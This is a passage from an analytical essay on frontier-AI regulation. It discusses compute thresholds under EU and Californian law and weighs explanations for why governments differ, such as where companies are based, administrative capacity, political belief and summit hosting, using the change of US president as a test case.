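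Computing power is only a rough measure of danger. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts a model released in 2023 above the European threshold. If better methods cut the computing power needed by a factor of ten, a developer could match a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations using only 2 × 10²⁵, and the new model would not trigger the Californian duties.

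This is also a problem for Belfield's view that thresholds should rise over time so that they cover only a few frontier systems. Because training is becoming more efficient, a fixed threshold already misses some capable models, and a higher one would miss more. In the EU, the Commission can partly remedy this by moving a model that falls below the threshold into the stricter category. California state officials must review the definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature.

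### Why the results are so uneven

Where frontier AI companies are based helps explain which governments can test models before release. The United States has most of the leading laboratories, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A company has reasons to cooperate with a government that can affect its offices, staff and contracts. But where companies are based is a poor explanation for differences in laws. The EU has stricter rules than Britain although it has fewer leading laboratories, and California regulates companies that the federal government leaves alone.

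Administrative capacity explains part of the difference between AI regulation in rich and poor countries. A regulator needs engineers who understand the models, lawyers who can write the rules, and money to pay them. Kenya would struggle to pay for a body like Britain's, however seriously its president took the risk of losing control of AI. But governments don't always use the capacity they have. Japan and Singapore have excellent civil services and no binding duties on frontier developers, and the United States could easily afford to spend more than $10 million a year on testing.

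Another possible explanation is that governments built more if they already believed the warning. Britain partly fits this explanation. Rishi Sunak spoke about extinction before he opened the institute, but neither he nor his successors passed a law on frontier AI. The EU had proposed most of the AI Act before the open letters of 2023, though concern about advanced models is probably part of why it added the rules on systemic risk. Belief is also hard to measure independently. A researcher who treats a new institute as evidence that a government believed the warning can't also use that institute as evidence that belief leads governments to create institutes.

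Eleven cases are too few to separate these explanations. Even if each explanation is reduced to a yes-or-no question, the answers can combine in eight ways, which leaves an average of fewer than two cases per combination. Some combinations have no cases at all. For example, no jurisdiction in the tables has frontier companies and a weak administration, so where frontier companies are present, their effect can't be told apart from that of a strong administration.

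The cases also influenced one another. Japan followed the British model, New York followed California, and California is part of the United States. Similarities between them are therefore not independent evidence.

Hosting a summit may also have led governments to create AI safety institutes, because hosts want to have something to announce. Britain, South Korea, France and India all hosted summits in the main series, and each set up or announced an institute either before hosting or within about a year afterward. But governments that already cared about AI were also more likely to volunteer as hosts.

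Changes within one country are more informative than another comparison between countries. Between 2024 and 2025, the companies and civil service in the United States stayed much the same, but a president who rejected the warning replaced one who had partly accepted it. The federal reporting duties ended on the new president's first day, while the testing agreements survived. This suggests that binding duties depend more on political leaders' beliefs than voluntary testing does. However, this is only one case, and the new president also had different donors, advisers and general views on regulation.
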